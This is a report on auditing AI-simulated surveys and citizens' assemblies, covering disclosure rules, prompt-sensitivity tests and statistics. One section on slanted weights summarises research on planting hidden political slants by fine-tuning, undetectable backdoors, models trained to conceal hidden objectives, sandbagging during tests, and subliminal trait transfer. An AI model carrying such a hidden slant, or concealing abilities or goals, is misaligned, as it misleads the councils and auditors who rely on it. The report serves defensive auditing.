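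Most residents would then have to take the auditors' word for what is in the profiles. The auditors also need access before the council votes. AAPOR lets researchers hold back a dataset for up to a year after they publish their findings, and the council would probably have voted by then.

An operator can avoid much of the conflict by inventing profiles that match the census only in aggregate and publishing them in full. But it then can't ask real people whether their simulated counterparts represent them accurately.

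### The Axios case and the disclosure rules

Outsiders won't ask for any of this if they don't know that a result came from a simulation. On 19 March 2026, the news site Axios interviewed Olivia Walton of Heartland Forward, a think tank that was starting a campaign on maternal health. Axios' *Olivia Walton* (2026) reported new findings by the firm Aaru that a majority of people trust their own doctors and nurses. The article originally didn't mention that Aaru, a billion-dollar New York start-up, simulates people (New Statesman, 2026) and hadn't asked any real ones. An editor's note now says that Axios updated the story to describe Aaru as an AI simulation research firm.

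The think tank had disclosed the simulation, but under a misleading name. Heartland Forward's *Maternal Health Poll* (2026) has a short paragraph about Aaru's simulated individuals but presents its percentages as the answers of "respondents". Nearly 60% of these respondents supposedly reported that they or someone close to them had had complications in pregnancy or childbirth. Simulated respondents have no such experiences, so that figure can only be a prediction of what real people would report.

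The majorities in the Axios story were 52.6% for physicians and 52.1% for nurses, so a three-point shift would have reversed both. In the reactor experiment by Jang and colleagues, the choice of model alone moved the result by 60 points. Readers can't tell how fragile the Aaru figures are, because Heartland Forward gave no model, prompts, question wording or exact number of simulated people. Yet it claimed that Aaru's data had proven "exceptionally accurate" and that the method, unlike traditional polling, isn't subject to bias. The Straits Times reported that on the eve of the 2024 presidential election, Aaru's simulation had Kamala Harris winning narrowly. Because the race was close, this near miss is weak evidence against the method, but it hardly supports a claim of exceptional accuracy.

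The label can also get lost when someone repeats a figure. Twelve days after the interview, Axios' *Heartland Forward targets maternal mortality — but Arkansas lags* (2026) repeated another figure from the simulation, citing the nonprofit as saying that 88% of Americans recognise maternal mortality as a serious issue. Anyone who quotes that sentence alone presents a simulated figure as a fact about Americans.

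The poll aggregator FiftyPlusOne responded by refusing to include any poll with AI-generated respondents in its averages. Its main statistical argument, in *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026), is that simulating 50,000 people instead of 500 produces more output from the same model but no new information about the public. FiftyPlusOne also expects different simulations to share errors that averaging wouldn't cancel out, since the simulations may draw on the same texts and earlier polls.

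AAPOR's revised code, which came three months after the Axios story, reserves the words "poll" and "survey" for data that come mainly from human respondents. AAPOR's *Summary of changes for membership vote* (2026) lists the duty to explain how artificial samples were created as new. Members must also publish the exact question wording and any instructions to chatbots, which should cover most prompts. They must report how many humans answered and how researchers checked the AI's work. Within 30 days of a request, they must supply enough detail for others to replicate their statistical modelling.

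ICC/ESOMAR ask for less technical detail. Researchers and their clients must disclose whether AI or synthetic data played a significant role in published findings, and how far humans oversaw the work. They must also avoid "undue selectivity of the findings", and a complaints panel could reasonably apply that phrase to an operator that reported only one run out of forty.

Neither code mentions seeds, weights or discarded runs, so an operator could comply with both and still leave outsiders unable to repeat its simulation. The codes also mainly bind members of the associations that adopt them, and a technology company or think tank may not belong to one.

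Several American bills from 2026 cover related subjects. A New York bill would make news organisations label AI-generated content, and might cover a story about a simulated survey (PYMNTS, *NY Bill Would Require Disclosure of AI-Generated Material in News Stories*, 2026). Illinois General Assembly's *SB2996* (2026) would require labels on political advertisements made wholly or substantially by AI. The federal bill described in PolicyRisk's *AI Transparency in Elections Act of 2026* (2026) would cover AI-generated images, audio and video in political messages, so it would probably not apply to a simulated percentage in plain text.

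Without waiting for a law, a council can write the release list into its contract with the operator, require the word "simulated" in the same sentence as every published percentage, and withhold the final payment until an outsider has repeated the run.

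## Examine the model weights for a built-in slant

If someone has trained the model in the invented water assembly to favour higher charges, an outsider who repeats the simulation will get the same slanted votes as the operator. Publishing the weights lets outsiders confirm which model the operator ran, but it doesn't expose the slant. Anyone can read a slanted prompt and object to it, but the weights are billions of numbers, and no single one represents an opinion about water. Outsiders have to run experiments on the model to discover its leanings.

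### How a model's own position pulls a debate

Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) gave an early and clear demonstration in *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*. They had a language model write life stories for 40 Republicans and 40 Democrats, then staged debates on gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. A third speaker, the default agent, was told only "You are an American", so its answers showed the model's own position. Before each debate and after every round, the researchers privately asked all the agents to rate how serious the problem was from 0 to 10. They ran each debate 40 times with different life stories and averaged the ratings. The main results came from GPT-3.5, but the open-weight models Mistral 7B and Solar 10.7B behaved similarly.

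The default agent hardly moved, and the partisans drifted towards it. It leaned towards the Democrat on every topic except immigration, so the Republican's views shifted a lot. The drift continued when the researchers removed the default agent, so its arguments can't have been the cause. Two Republicans debating each other also became more moderate, whereas a study of real partisans in England had found that like-minded groups grew more polarised.

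The researchers then changed the model's position to see whether the agents' views would change too. They asked a Republican agent 100 general political questions, collected 20 answers to each, and fine-tuned Mistral on these 2,000 answers. The training took less than ten minutes on one graphics card. When they repeated the debates with the original life stories, all the agents, including the Democrat, rated climate change as less serious and were more concerned about illegal immigration than before. Training on a Democrat's answers had the opposite effect.

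A general test of ability would have done little to reveal the slant. In the most effective version of the training, the default agent's final rating of racism fell from 8.4 to 0.4, while the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from 59% to 57%. Cruder versions lowered the score more. An operator that needs five extra votes could probably get them with a much smaller change.

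### The same pull in newer models

These were small or old models, and each debate had two or three agents. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) repeated the partisan debates with later models such as Llama 3.2 and found that Republican agents again shifted more than Democratic ones.

Jang and colleagues applied Taubenfeld and colleagues' protocol to current models. They filled some rooms entirely with supporters of one position, some entirely with opponents, and split others evenly. On six of seven questions, all three kinds of room ended with similar positions, and sometimes the final majority backed a position that nobody had held at the start. A one-line reminder of each citizen's starting position sharply reduced the movement in all six models. This limits the model's pull, but citizens who hardly ever change position aren't much use in a simulation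 of deliberation.

Discussion can also magnify a small bias. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, told an agent how everyone else in its group had voted and asked it to choose between two opinions. They did this with nine models and 100 pairs of opinions. The probability that an agent chose the first opinion closely followed

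$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[1 + \tanh\big(\beta(m+h)\big)\right]$$

where $m$ is the group's current lead for that opinion, from -1 to 1, $\beta$ is the strength of the tendency to follow the majority, and $h$ is the model's own bias.

Suppose a slanted model in the invented water assembly has a bias of 0.1 towards the plan. If citizens follow one another weakly ($\beta = 0.5$), a citizen in an evenly split room votes yes 52.5% of the time, and the assembly settles at about 55%. If they follow one another strongly ($\beta = 1.5$), that citizen votes yes 57% of the time, but the assembly settles at about 95%. Auditors who question citizens one at a time could therefore badly underestimate the effect of a slant. However, the agents in this experiment exchanged only votes. In the debates that Jang and colleagues ran, hearing the other speakers made little difference to the final result, so the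 group may amplify a slant less when citizens exchange arguments.

### Three kinds of slant

A general slant affects many subjects, so a broad questionnaire would probably reveal it. For example, a model might lean towards environmental rules whether the question is about water, cars or packaging.

A slant can also be limited to one topic or cue. Such a model would behave normally on schools and buses but favour the water plan, perhaps only when the briefing mentions drought. Auditors who never raised the subject would miss the slant.

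A model can also inherit an unintended slant from its training data, for example if another model with the same slant wrote some of that data.

No set of checks can rule out all three. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that some alterations can't be detected by any efficient test. For certain kinds of model, this is true even when the tester has the complete weights and training data. A clean audit can be evidence against tampering, but it can't certify that a model is neutral.

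### Compare the model with its parent

The quickest check is to compare the hash of the operator's weights with the hash of the developer's public release. If they match, the operator hasn't altered the weights, and any slant in them came from the developer.

If the operator fine-tuned the model, it should also publish the version from before fine-tuning. Auditors can then run the whole assembly on both versions with the same prompts and profiles. In the invented water assembly, if each version ran 100 times and votes were independent, chance would typically produce a difference of about 0.7 points between the two averages, so a five-point slant would be unmistakable. The comparison can even expose a slant that depends on one phrase, as long as that phrase is in the published prompts.

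A difference doesn't prove steering, however, because Leike's proposal depends on fine-tuning a model with recordings of real deliberations, which should change how it votes. The operator would have to explain the difference and show that it brings the simulated citizens closer to real ones. The parent model may also have a slant, which this comparison wouldn't reveal.

Auditors can also look inside the model for traces of its fine-tuning. As a model reads text, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares these numbers in a fine-tuned model and its parent while both read web pages unrelated to the training. The differences often pointed to the subject of the training. For a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, they translated into words such as "stocks" and "investments".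 An AI investigator with these clues did more than twice as well at identifying the general purpose of the training as one that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data removed most of these traces, so the method is more likely to catch a careless operator than a careful one.

### Question the model without a profile

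Auditors who have no parent model can question the model directly, without assigning it a profile. This takes few resources and works on hosted models whose weights are secret. It also seems a natural way to predict the direction of the drift, since the partisans in the experiment by Taubenfeld and colleagues moved towards an agent with almost no profile.

The prediction can fail badly with newer models. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-6-sol the climate technology question, it picked renewables every time without a profile, but only 12% of the time when simulating citizens with full life stories. On a question about climate strategy, support for one of the two positions was 1% without profiles and 97% with them. An auditor who tested the model only without profiles would have expected the wrong majority on both questions.

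If a model with no profile strongly favours the water plan when asked directly, auditors have a reason to look further, but a balanced answer doesn't show that the model has no slant. They should put the same question to simulated citizens with many different profiles, both alone and after a debate.

### Run the assembly on other developers' models

Auditors can also run the published assembly on models from other companies and compare the results. A model whose results differ greatly from the rest deserves an explanation, but models that no one has deliberately slanted already differ so much that this check can find only a very large slant.

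If differences between models follow a bell curve, the 60-point range among the six models in the South Korean reactor experiment suggests a standard deviation of roughly 24 points. If an operator added five points to one model, the change would be only about a fifth of a standard deviation, and nobody could distinguish it from ordinary variation. Comparing a model with its parent is far more sensitive because the two otherwise have the same history.

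### What blind audits have found

In a blind audit, one team plants a hidden behaviour in a model and another team tries to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 exercise by Marks and colleagues in which three of four teams discovered that a model had a hidden objective.

Auditors did much worse in a harder exercise. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, built five models, some of which concealed their abilities during tests. The others were harmless but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. After 160 hours, the auditors had misjudged most of the models and accused harmless ones. Being able to train the models brought out the concealed abilities and helped somewhat, but the auditors still misjudged most of the models. Although the exercise tested for hidden ability rather than political slant,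 the false accusations are a warning for a council, because an honest operator's model may have odd habits too.

Sheshadri and colleagues tested many more models, planting 14 behaviours in 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B and training the models not to admit to them. Two behaviours were close to the kind of slant that could affect a simulated public. One was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and the other was scepticism about AI regulation that appeared when the conversation turned to specific legislation. An AI investigator examined every model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses, and the researchers counted a success if any was right.

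The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time using ordinary conversation alone, and 58% with the best tool. That tool used a second model to write many varied openings, which the model under investigation then continued as plain text outside the usual chat format. Access to the model's internals helped less. One internal method, meant to make the model more honest, lowered the success rate to 22.3%, partly because the model reported faults it didn't have, which misled the investigator.

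Internal access did help in some cases. For one version of the model that opposed AI regulation, the investigator found the behaviour through conversation in only 1 of 16 attempts, compared with 8 when it could see which concepts were active inside the model. Two of the tools that generated varied prompts revealed it in 15. Success also depended greatly on how a model had acquired its behaviour. The average success rate across all tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest.

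The auditors of the invented water assembly would have a large advantage because they would already know that the hidden behaviour concerns water, so they could spend all their time measuring how the model treats the plan. But without a parent model or answers from real people for comparison, they could establish only that the model supports the plan, not that it supports the plan more than an unslanted model would.

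The council should therefore ask for the weights, the parent model and enough computing time to run both. It should also ask the auditors to test their methods on a model with a planted slant of known size. If they can't find a planted five-point slant, their failure to find one that size in the operator's model is very weak evidence that it has none.

### Why reading the training data isn't enough

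Training records can help explain a difference that the auditors find. For a fine-tuned model, the records should include the data and their hash, the training program, its settings and seed, and the names of any models that wrote part of the data. Outsiders could then repeat the fine-tuning and check whether they get the same model. This is practical for a ten-minute job like the one Taubenfeld and colleagues ran, but rarely possible for the parent model, since most developers that publish weights don't publish all the original training data.

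Even complete training data may not reveal a slant. In a 2025 experiment by Cloud and colleagues, a model told to love owls wrote sequences of numbers. The researchers removed any answers that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the rest. The copy then chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. This transfer of a trait through unrelated data is called subliminal learning. The researchers also found that harmful behaviour could pass through number sequences.

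In *You Didn't Have to Say it like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) found the effect in ordinary sentences. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal and asked it to rephrase sentences about other subjects without changing their meaning. Another model rejected loose paraphrases. When that animal was the dolphin, a copy of GPT-4.1 nano trained on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases favoured dolphins 19 percentage points more often than a copy trained on paraphrases from a model without the instruction. The gain was still 18 points when the original sentences insulted dolphins. The effect was also strong for eagles, but it was small for two other animals, and the result for owls could have been chance.

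For a simulated public, this means a model with a political slant might pass it on through data that never mention politics. Researchers have not yet shown that a slant on something as specific as a water tariff can be passed on this way, and the effect may be fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found it only with LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves computation by training a small addition to the model and leaving the original weights unchanged. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and it usually disappeared when the standing instructions differed between training and testing.

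That is reassuring about large commercial models, but less so about models that an operator fine-tunes itself. Taubenfeld and colleagues used a form of LoRA, and an operator in a hurry probably would too. The operator also writes both the training prompts and the assembly prompts, so the two sets could easily match.

Inspecting the data with more advanced tools has had mixed results. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that a model's activations showed no sign of the hidden trait as it processed the data. Part of the trait could be recovered in some cases by calculating how the data would change the weights, but this method failed completely when the trait had come from a prompt. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reviews newer methods, including one that can pick out the suspicious part of an otherwise harmless dataset.

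The finished model may be easier to examine than the data. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes a search for words that a trained model had become unusually likely to use. In the main test, the word for the hidden trait was among the top five candidates every time, even though the auditors didn't know what to look for. The method couldn't identify broader behaviours, and a lean towards one side of a policy debate is probably more like a broader behaviour than a preference for a single word.

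People who read ordinary-looking training data also struggle to predict its effects. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) reports that machine-learning researchers correctly predicted a side effect in 63% of trials, where guessing would give 50%, while a leading language model was correct in 86%.

So the training records should show both what the data contain and where they came from. Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking the data's origin and testing the model that wrote them. In the water assembly, if another model wrote the fine-tuning examples, the auditors should ask that model about the water plan too.

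### Fix the model before anyone knows the question

The publication date of a model's weights can rule out some tampering that no inspection would find. If a developer published the weights before the council drafted its water plan, nobody can have trained them to favour that plan. The council could adopt one model each January, record the hash of its weights, and use only that version for that year's simulations.

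An older model can still have a general slant. Some questions are also easy to foresee, and a water company might expect an argument about tariffs years before the council drafts a plan. An operator could also test twenty old models and choose the one most favourable to the plan. The council should therefore choose the model itself, or draw it at random from a list it published in advance.

The rule conflicts with the proposal by Thomas and colleagues to register the prompts first and use a model released afterwards. That order stops the operator from tuning its prompts to the model, but it gives a developer time to slant the model's answer to the question. For a town's water plan, the greater danger is that the operator will rehearse privately, since no large developer is likely to alter its model over a local tariff. For a national referendum, or for the value judgments that Leike wants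 to use in training future models, the developer could have a strong interest in the result. In those cases an older model would be safer, with a briefing that supplies any recent facts it lacks.

### Use models from rival developers

An assembly that uses several companies' models is harder for any one company to steer, if the operator combines the results sensibly. Suppose three models give the invented water plan 46%, 48% and 50%, and someone then slants the third to give 65%. The average rises from 48% to 53%, which is enough to announce a majority, but the median, or middle result, stays at 48%. If honest models are as far apart as those in the reactor experiment, though, replacing one could move the median a long way. The operator should therefore register the list of models and the rule for combining them beforehand, and publish all three results.

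Another option is to mix the models within each debate. In *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Okawa (2026) studied groups of identical agents that chose investments together. At low temperatures, a modest initial preference for American shares became a consensus within one or two rounds. Her theory and experiments suggest that groups of varied agents are less prone to this. Mixing models also needn't split the agents into rival camps by model. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, neutral agents didn't side more often with the partisan agent that ran on their own model.

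Agreement between rival companies' models is still weak evidence that a result is right. Developers train their models on much of the same public text and use similar methods to make them helpful, so the models can acquire the same slant even if the companies have no contact. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The errors of any two models correlated at between 0.74 and 0.82, whereas those of two human forecasters usually correlate at between 0.1 and 0.3.

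When every pair of $k$ models has the same error correlation $r$, and their errors are of similar size, averaging them is worth only as much as averaging

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

independent ones. With the average correlation of 0.77, three models are worth about 1.2 independent models, and even a hundred would be worth no more than 1.3. Paying for better models may not help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, even when they come from different companies and have different designs.

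The exact figures may not apply to a simulated assembly, because value judgments, unlike forecasts, often have no right answer. But simulated debates also show signs of a shared narrowness. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) reviews 1,980 debates, simulated with 11 model configurations, on 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies. The simulated groups had about a third of the diversity of views found in the human assemblies. Giving the agents different personas didn't make their views develop as people's did.

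If models from three rival companies all put the water plan near 48%, the council can be fairly confident that no single company has pushed the result. All three could still be too favourable to the plan, and a fourth model trained on the same texts would probably make the same mistake.

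## Test whether the result depends on the wording of the prompts

Even if nobody has tampered with the model, the operator may have chosen the prompt because of the result it produced. Auditors can't tell this from reading the prompt, because wording that looks fair to a person can greatly change a language model's output. They can have other people write prompts for the same assembly, run them all, and check whether the operator's prompt gives an unusual result.

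Researchers first noticed the problem in ordinary tests of language models. In 2024, Sclar and colleagues found that formatting alone could change a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points (cited in Messing, 2026, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*). That same year, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues showed that the order and labels of the options affect models' survey answers.

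### How far small changes move the answers

More recent work compares these effects with ordinary variation between seeds. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) gave language models the demographic profiles of real survey respondents and asked for each person's answers. Reversing the order of the options changed 10% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers to American questions and 11% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. On questions from the World Values Survey, it changed 14% and 23%. Writing the same facts in the profile as a sentence instead of a list changed about 9% of the American answers. A new seed changed only 1% and 3%.

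In the invented water assembly, a 10% change in answers would be ten votes. If five moved each way, support for the plan would stay at 48%, but if all ten moved towards it, the plan would have a 58% majority. Auditors therefore need to see the totals as well as the number of changed answers.

The effect of wording differs greatly between models and questions. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) asked 12 models ten questions about values, using 30 versions of the instructions in a neutral, friendly or combative tone. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 how justifiable homosexuality is, 25 of 29 rewordings changed the answer, though the answers typically varied by only about one point on a ten-point scale. Tone made almost no difference to one small model, Qwen2.5-3B, but it moved another, Mistral-7B, about as far on a map of cultural values as some countries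 are from each other. The instructions described a generic person, so simulated citizens with detailed profiles may react differently.

*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) reviews research in which models' personality scores also depended on whether the answer options were labeled with letters or numbers. In one study it cites, trivial changes could alter a model's answers more than 70% of the time. But many of the changes in answers are small. *The Generation Gap* (2024) reports that eight prompts produced inconsistent answers to 56% of World Values Survey questions, but on nearly all questions more than half the answers fell on the same option or the one next to it.

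The *answer format* can make a policy look popular even if few simulated citizens would choose it from a longer list. When Jang and colleagues made simulated Koreans choose between two housing policies, 98% picked looser income limits for housing loans. When they could choose from the original survey's full list, fewer than 3% put either policy in their top two, and almost all put dedicated housing supply there instead.

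The answer format can also change the result. In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), simulated answers about retirement bunched around a few values when the model had to use multiples of ten, and spread out more smoothly when it could use any number from 0 to 100. Both formats gave averages that were too low. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) cites evidence that a model's most probable first word often doesn't match the answer it gives when it can write freely. An operator that reads votes from the first word could therefore get a different total from one that lets simulated citizens answer freely.

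*Profile detail* can matter more than all of this. In the Korean climate question, support for renewables was 12% with full profiles and 76% with demographics only.

Prompts don't always matter this much. Messing found that wording explained less than 0.5% of the variation in one set of safety ratings, while the choice of rating model mattered far more. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), prompts explained 36% of the variation in output quality but only 4% of the variation in quantity. An operator can't assume a prompt is harmless just because a similar one was harmless on another task.

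### Which changes keep the meaning

A fair test compares prompts that ask the same question. Messing requires alternative prompts to keep the same task, inserted material, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring method. The table applies these requirements to the invented water assembly.

| Change to the prompt | Same question? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Replace "household" with "home", or reorder two sentences | Yes | The facts and the choice stay the same |
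| Put "no" before "yes" | Yes | Neither order is more correct |
| Turn a profile from a list into a sentence | Yes, if it keeps every fact | Only the layout changes |
| Remove the option to abstain | No | Undecided citizens have to take a side |
| Replace yes or no with a score from 0 to 10 | No | Someone has to decide which scores count as support |
| Mention last summer's drought | No | It gives citizens a reason to vote yes |
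| Call the charge a "tax" | Disputed | The bill is the same, but the word may put people off |

Software can generate many of these changes. *QSTN* (2025) describes a program that reverses options, substitutes synonyms, paraphrases questions and removes the "don't know" option. An auditor should leave out the last change or test it separately, because it affects which answers a citizen can give.

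Paraphrasing can also change a prompt's meaning. For an experiment on simulated shoppers in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, Helm and Priebe (2026) had a language model write and check 50 ways to say that someone wants to buy sneakers. The list includes "running shoes" and "comfortable athletic shoes", which someone looking for fashionable sneakers might not want. They let whoever runs the survey decide which wordings are equivalent, but they print all 50, so readers can check whether they agree.

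Paraphrasing a question can also hide a fault. Nguyen and Ahmad at first asked about "the role of God" because one model sometimes refused the original question, "How important is God". The new wording concealed the refusals and made this the least reliable of the ten questions. When they restored the original wording, the question's typical noise fell by about a third and the refusals became visible again.

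People react to wording too. In the US General Social Survey, the share who say the country spends too little is typically around 40 points higher for "assistance to the poor" than for "welfare". If simulated citizens prefer a "water charge" to a "water tax", they may be reproducing a real human reaction. But models don't reliably react to the same things as people. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) compared nine models with known human reactions to five kinds of change in a survey question. No model matched people on all five, and every model also gave different answers after changes that don't affect people's answers.

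Models can miss real differences too. Cummins describes a 2025 study by Schröder and colleagues in which small rewordings changed the meaning of moral scenarios. People changed their judgments, while the models gave nearly the same ratings as before. So two prompts that produce the same simulated vote may not mean the same thing.

The best evidence comes from giving each wording to a random half of a reference panel, as survey researchers have long done. With 1,000 people, the margin of error on the difference is about six points, so this would catch something like the welfare effect but miss a subtle slant. For smaller differences, the council could ask supporters and opponents of the plan whether someone could reasonably vote yes under one wording and no under the other. They must decide before seeing any simulated votes. Otherwise, auditors could throw out a version because it changed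 the result, and that change is the evidence they are looking for.

### Have opposing teams write the alternatives

Everyone who writes prompts for the test should work from the same brief. For the invented water assembly, the brief would fix the facts about the plan, the contents of each profile, the voting options and the number of rounds, but leave the wording open. Supporters, opponents and people with no stake in the plan would each write 33 versions of the prompts, without running any of them on the water question. Each team could then challenge the others' versions, and a neutral person would settle disputes.

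Opposing teams are useful because each will notice slants that the other misses, but they also have a reason to cheat. Suppose the operator's prompt gives 61% support and the supporters want to protect that result. If they write 33 versions that average 58%, about nine of those will probably reach 61%, and the operator's result will no longer stand out. The auditors should therefore show each team's results separately as well as together.

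The number of writers matters as much as the number of versions. If nine people write 11 versions each, and each person's versions resemble one another, the 99 versions may be little more informative than nine. Having many people write one or two versions each would be better. A language model could easily produce thousands, but they might all share the same patterns of wording.

Someone also has to test every version of the prompt on an unrelated question to check that it works. In Messing's analysis of a multiple-choice test, four prompts gave similar scores, and prompts accounted for only 2.7% of the uncertainty. A fifth didn't tell the model to answer with a letter, so the software cut off many answers. If Messing had counted those answers as wrong, the share due to prompts would have risen to 70%, and one broken prompt would have made the model look very sensitive to wording.

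### Separate the effect of prompts from the effect of seeds

The auditors run every version many times, because a single run could give a high result by luck. They should give the operator's prompt the same number of fresh runs as the others and ignore the figure the operator reported, since the operator may have chosen which runs to report. They can derive the seeds from one public number combined with a different label for each version.

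Suppose there are $V$ alternative versions with $R$ runs each. Let $\bar{y}_v$ be the average support under version $v$, and $\bar{y}$ the average of all the versions. The auditors first calculate the variance between runs of the same version, and average it over the versions to get $\hat\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}$. The variance due to prompts is then

$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}} = \frac{1}{V-1}\sum_{v=1}^{V}(\bar{y}_v-\bar{y})^2 - \frac{\hat\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}{R}$$

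The first term measures how much the versions' averages differ. Some of that difference is luck, and the second term removes it.

In the invented assembly, suppose individual runs of one version have a standard deviation of 5 points, and the auditors run each version 25 times. Random variation between runs then adds 5²/25, or 1, to the variance of the averages. If the 99 averages have a variance of 26, the prompts account for the other 25, a standard deviation of 5 points. With one run per version, the variance would be about 50, and the auditors could not tell how much of it came from the prompts. *Brittlebench* (2026), which divides up the variation in models' test results in a similar way, treats its estimate for prompts as an upper limit because it may include some random variation.

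Running one version of a prompt more times can't replace testing more versions. With 2,500 runs of a single version, the invented operator could report a margin of error of 0.2 points, even though its choice of words would typically have moved the result by 5 points. If the auditors spread those runs over 100 versions, the average would have a standard error of about 0.5 points, which would include the uncertainty from wording.

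Helm and Priebe show that a standard test can go badly wrong when it ignores this. They divided their 50 sneaker paraphrases into two groups and compared the groups, so there was no real difference in preference. A standard test with 50 simulated shoppers should have reported a difference about 5% of the time, but for most of their ten models it did so in more than half the trials. It treated every shopper as separate evidence, although a paraphrase tends to move many shoppers in the same direction. Their own test, which compares paraphrases instead of shoppers, reported a difference close to 5% of the time.

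They also compared ways to divide a fixed number of queries between paraphrases and repeats. For one Mistral model with 50 shoppers, they detected the difference between sneakers and boots every time with 20 paraphrases run five times each, but only 49% of the time with five paraphrases run 20 times each.

### Rank the operator's prompt

The auditors now put the operator's prompt in order with the alternatives. In the invented example, it averages 61% support, and only one of the 99 alternatives reaches 61% or more. The formula for checking a suspicious seed also works here:

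$$p = \frac{k+1}{N+1} = \frac{1+1}{99+1} = 0.02$$

Here $N$ is the number of alternatives and $k$ is the number that give at least as much support as the operator's prompt. If the operator's prompt were another attempt at the same brief, it would be equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it would rank first or second 2% of the time.

This calculation assumes that the operator wrote its prompt to the same brief, under similar conditions. If the operator had an earlier brief that asked citizens to consider future generations, its prompt could stand out for that reason alone. An operator that spent a month removing technical faults may also get a different result from volunteers who spent an hour. The council should therefore settle the brief before anyone writes a prompt. It should also decide in advance whether unusually high figures, unusually low figures, or both would be suspicious.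 If the auditors would have objected equally to an unusually low figure, they should double the probability to 0.04.

A council that tests many questions will find some unusual prompts by chance. With 20 independent questions and a threshold of 5%, an honest operator has a 64% chance of failing at least once. The simplest correction is to divide the threshold by the number of questions, which gives 0.25%. But the lowest probability that 99 alternatives can give is 1%, so the auditors would need at least 399 for every question to reach 0.25%.

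The Benjamini–Hochberg method, which Chen and colleagues used for their many comparisons, is less demanding. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the results it flags. The auditors sort the $m$ probabilities from smallest to largest and find the last one in the list that satisfies

$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{i}{m}\,q$$

where $i$ is its place in the list and $q$ is the share of false alarms they will accept. They flag that result and all the smaller ones. With 20 questions and $q$ at 5%, a single first place among 100 prompts wouldn't be enough, but four first places would. The water result of 0.02 would not count as unusual on its own if it came from a batch of 20.

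### An unusual prompt, a wide spread or a narrow one

An unusual result such as the 61% suggests that someone selected the prompt for its outcome, but it doesn't prove intent. The auditors can remove the operator's sentences one at a time to find which one raises support. If it is a line that tells the simulated citizens to think about their grandchildren, the council can ask why it is there and decide whether it belongs in the brief. The operator might have a good answer, such as evidence that the line makes simulated citizens respond more like real ones.

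A prompt whose result falls near the middle doesn't prove that the operator was honest either. As with seeds, an operator that wanted only a narrow majority could try prompts until one gave 51%, and about 27 of the 99 alternatives would give at least that much.

A *wide* spread is a problem even if the operator is honest. In the invented assembly, support for the plan would fall between about 40% and 56% in nine out of ten versions, so equally reasonable prompts could show it losing heavily or winning clearly. No single figure from that range deserves much trust. The average of all the versions is precise, but it reflects the prompts the teams happened to write and could differ from the public's opinion.

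If the spread is narrow, the council can worry less about wording. But every version still uses the same weights, profiles and brief, so rewording can't expose a slant in any of those. Nguyen and Ahmad warn that consistent answers aren't necessarily valid. On the question about homosexuality, four of their models always gave a score of 10 out of 10, and no real country is that unanimous.

### Publish the whole distribution

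The operator should publish every version of the instructions with its author's team, its average and its number of runs. It should list refusals separately, because a model that refuses every time could otherwise look perfectly consistent. Two of the models that Nguyen and Ahmad tested refused at least one question under all 30 versions.

The headline figure should be the median across all versions of the prompt, along with the range that contains the middle 90% of results. For the invented water plan, the operator could write: "Simulated support was 48% under the median prompt and between 40% and 56% under nine in ten prompts. Our own prompt gave 61%." When the range includes 50%, as it does here, the council shouldn't announce a majority either way.

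This rule also reduces the benefit of searching for a favourable prompt. Messing estimated that a developer could gain 56 rating points by submitting 27 versions of a chatbot to a public ranking and publishing only the best score. Averaging over five prompts and three judging models cut the possible gain to 32 points. In the water assembly, replacing one of 100 prompts would hardly move the median, so an operator that wanted a majority would have to influence the brief or many of the writers.

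## Divide control of the simulation among several parties

Even with sealed designs, public seeds and tests of the wording, outsiders must rely on one person's honesty if that person seals the files, starts the runs and publishes the totals. Banks and election offices deal with this problem through separation of duties, which means nobody can complete a sensitive task without the help of someone who doesn't answer to them.

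### Keep the people who choose away from the votes

An operator who wants to steer a simulation reliably has to change something and then see how it affected the vote, so the most useful separation is between the people who make choices and the people who can see results. The table applies this separation to the invented water assembly.

| Power | Possible holder | Powers the same holder should not have |
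|---|---|---|
| Framing the question | Councillors from both sides | Counting |
| Choosing profiles | The regional statistics office | Execution |
| Choosing the model | A university | Prompts |
| Writing prompts | Writers from both sides | Execution, model choice |
| Execution (running the simulation) | A computing centre in another city | Prompts, profiles, release |
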